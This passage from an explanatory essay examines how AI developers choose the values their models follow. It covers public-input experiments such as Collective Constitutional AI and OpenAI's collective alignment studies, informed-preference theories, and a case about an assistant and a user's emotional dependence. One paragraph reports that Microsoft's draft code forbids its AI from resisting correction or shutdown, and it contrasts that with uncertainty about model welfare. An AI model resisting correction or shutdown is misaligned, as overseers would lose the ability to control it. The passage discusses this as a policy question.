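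Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied similar ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers don't need to find the true moral theory. People will go on disagreeing about morality, and a company that trained its models on one theory would be imposing it on everyone who rejects it. Developers should instead look for fair principles that people with different moral views could endorse on reflection. Gabriel discussed three ways to find them:

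- Look for principles that people already share for different reasons. A Catholic and an atheist may both accept human rights, for example.
- Ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.
- Combine people's actual views, for instance by voting.

Vague principles are easy to agree on. Tom and the engineer both think an AI system should avoid harm, but they disagree about whether a 10% chance of wrongful refusals is acceptable. If a principle were precise enough to settle that, one of them would reject it. Voting would produce an answer, but people can also disagree about how to count the votes.

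### Asking the public to write the principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, published Collective Constitutional AI, an early attempt to involve the public. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles that the models use to criticise and revise their own answers. For this experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals.

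The organisers used software called Polis, which sorts people into groups that vote alike, and looked for statements that every group supported. If $a_g$ is the share of group $g$ that agrees with a statement, its score is roughly

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g a_g$$

Suppose two groups are the same size. A statement with 60% support in both scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other has the same overall support but scores only 0.27. The rule therefore favours principles that both groups can accept, much as Gabriel recommended.

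The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

The public's constitution left out statements that divided the groups. One would have put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. It therefore gave the model little guidance on one of the conflicts people cared about most.

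The public supplied the statements, but the organisers merged and reworded them and chose the scoring rule and the cut-off. The experiment produced a research model, although Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from the experiment to Claude 3's constitution. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, calls such experiments promising but still at an early stage.

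### Asking the public to judge answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people judged specific answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave.

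Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate their agreement with the document, because some of it could come from the ranking model's earlier training on data about human preferences.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the main outcomes:

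| Subject | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that the Model Spec allows it |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Kept the restrictions despite substantial support for loosening them |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred a change that participants supported |

OpenAI kept the restrictions on tailored political content because it feared large-scale targeting of individuals. This fear is largely a forecast, and participants had judged single answers without being asked to consider it. Some may have been like Ruth and would have changed their minds if they had thought the risk was high, while others may have been like Tom and would have put free political speech first anyway. OpenAI could have told a random half of them about the risk and asked everyone again. Because it didn't, nobody knows whether it corrected the participants'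 beliefs or overruled their values.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to find the reasons behind people's rankings. They used criteria that participants had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), including some the participants had written themselves. The criteria sometimes conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to point out the drawbacks for women.

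To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest possible total. With $\bar r$ for a criterion's average rating and $n$ for the number of people who rated it, the weight is

$$w = \bar r \times n^{1/4}$$

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average gets a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10. This gives unusual views a lot of influence, which may be good or bad, but it is a value judgement that the researchers made rather than the participants.

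A shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria per question, tends to reflect the most common views. One question came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Its short list includes affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs could ask Estlund's question of the survey's majority as well as of the company.

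The criteria explain only part of what people prefer. When 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the questions, they preferred the higher-scoring answer of a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order.

The criteria also reflect factual beliefs, not just values. One participant wanted an answer about universal basic income to treat the possibility that the policy discourages work as a serious consideration. Someone might want this because she thinks the effect is large, and change her mind if she learned that the effect was small.

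OpenAI used language models to clean and merge the criteria. Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to omit unusual views and make people seem more united than they are, and suggests showing participants how the software classified their input so that they can correct mistakes.

Surveys of values are another source. Because current models disproportionately reflect Western values, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, built a training dataset from the Integrated Values Survey. The survey uses nationally representative samples, so the dataset should represent more people than a study of volunteers who read English. But a person's general values don't always determine how she wants a chatbot to behave. For example, a devout woman may not want it to talk to her about God.

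### Who decides now

Microsoft is the latest large company to ask for public comments. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company consulted experts, published a draft code for its models in September, and then invited feedback for six weeks. It plans to train its models on the code. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide models from 2027.

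Microsoft left some questions open, such as how its AI should treat someone in a sensitive state, but its draft takes a firm position on others. It would require the AI never to resist correction or shutdown, describes the AI as "not conscious", and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. By contrast, Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status.

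Whether a model is conscious is a very hard question of fact, separate from the value question of what people would owe a conscious model. Dreksler and colleagues found that AI researchers are unsure when, if ever, AI will have subjective experience, so a company that trains models to deny being conscious is giving a definite answer to a question that experts leave open.

The companies have kept the final decision in all these cases. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It also accepts that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. If so, greater intelligence, whether in a model or an engineer, is not enough to settle those tradeoffs.

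OpenAI partly avoids having to settle disagreements over values by making many of its rules defaults that users can change. A user who wants harsh jokes about himself can ask for them, so people with different tastes don't have to agree on one rule. This works less well when a conversation affects someone else, such as a brother who will receive a letter the user is writing. It doesn't work at all for hard rules, which users can't change.

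### What people would want if they knew more

Public input may reflect mistaken beliefs. One proposed solution is to follow informed preferences, which are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

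Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity in 2004, as a goal for an AI far more powerful than any that existed. He called it coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

In the model of support, the simplest version replaces each person's probabilities with the best-informed ones, $p_k^{*}$, and keeps the person's own values:

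$$S_i^{*} = \sum_k p_k^{*}\, v_{ik}$$

If the audit of the benefits system is right, an AI that follows people's informed preferences would still count Tom as an opponent of the system, but it would count Ruth as a supporter even while she was signing a petition against it.

The calculation depends on separating beliefs from values, so it has the same weaknesses as the surveys and experiments that tried to do this. Althaus's simulation estimates informed preferences crudely and deliberative polls measure considered views directly, but neither can isolate the effect of learning facts. When Tom heard Joan describe months of waiting, he gave quick decisions more weight, which changed his $v$. If that counts as becoming better informed, the formula can't hold his values fixed, and the AI has to predict how his values would change with everything else he could learn.

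David Sobel raised a deeper objection in 1994. To compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, which she can't learn from a description alone. But some lives are the way they are partly because the people living them don't know the alternatives, as with someone who grows up in an isolated religious community and has never imagined leaving it. A fully informed person can't experience that life as the community's members do. If she tries one life after another, her memories of the first will affect how she experiences the second. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she still has to recall them all at the end and compare them from a single point of view, which may distort some of them. There may therefore be no fact about what she would want if she knew everything.

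Sobel's objection is strongest for choices between whole ways of life. Lonnie doesn't need years of experience being hydrated before he can prefer water. Many disputes about AI, such as whether a benefits system makes too many mistakes, are more like Lonnie's choice.

Estlund's question also applies to informed preferences. Even if a company correctly predicts that Ruth would change her mind, it isn't clear that it may act as if she already had. A company that wants to launch a new feature also has a reason to prefer a high estimate of how many opponents would change their minds, as Ruth would. Suppose 60% of people oppose the feature. If two-thirds of them would change their minds, informed support is 80%, but if only a sixth would, it is 50%.

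### Should an assistant discourage emotional dependence?

Suppose a widower called Frank talks to an AI assistant for three hours every evening and has stopped going to his chess club. The assistant could carry on as before or encourage him to see his friends. The disagreement about what it should do involves at least six questions:

| Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|
| Would Frank see his friends more if he used the assistant less? | How good is a machine's company compared with a friend's? |
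| Would encouragement send him back to the club or make him feel rejected? | How much hurt is worth risking to keep him in touch with friends? |
| Can the assistant tell a dependent user from a talkative one? | May it steer an adult who hasn't asked for help? |

Psychologists and engineers can make progress on the first column. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. A better test for Frank's case would be to encourage a randomly chosen half of heavy users to see other people.

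Suppose the trial found that encouragement kept 10 of every 100 heavy users in touch with their friends and made 30 feel rejected. If nothing else mattered, anyone who thinks losing touch is more than three times as bad as feeling rejected would consider encouragement worthwhile. If it kept only two in touch and still made 30 feel rejected, they would have to think losing touch is more than 15 times as bad. The trial can measure how often each outcome happens, but not how bad it is.

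Some people would object whatever the numbers were. One might say that Frank's evenings are his own business, and another that a life spent talking to a machine is poorer even if he is content. The word "dependence" also implies a judgement, since few people would have criticised Frank for depending on his wife. Researchers can avoid the word by measuring how often he sees friends and how upset he is when the assistant is unavailable.

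Asking what Frank would want if he were better informed is of limited help, because the assistant's choice could change the values by which he would judge it. This is a small version of Sobel's problem. If the assistant sends him back to the club, in a year he may be glad it did. If it doesn't, he may by then prefer its company to chess and be glad it didn't.

The assistant could instead ask people when they sign up how they would like it to respond if they came to rely on it. They would have to guess what relying on it would be like, but they would make the choice themselves. For people who don't answer, a deliberative poll informed by the trial could reasonably set the default. A company shouldn't set it alone, because it might earn more if Frank kept talking. OpenAI has committed not to optimise its models' answers for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit the user, but someone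 still has to decide whether Frank's three hours benefit him.
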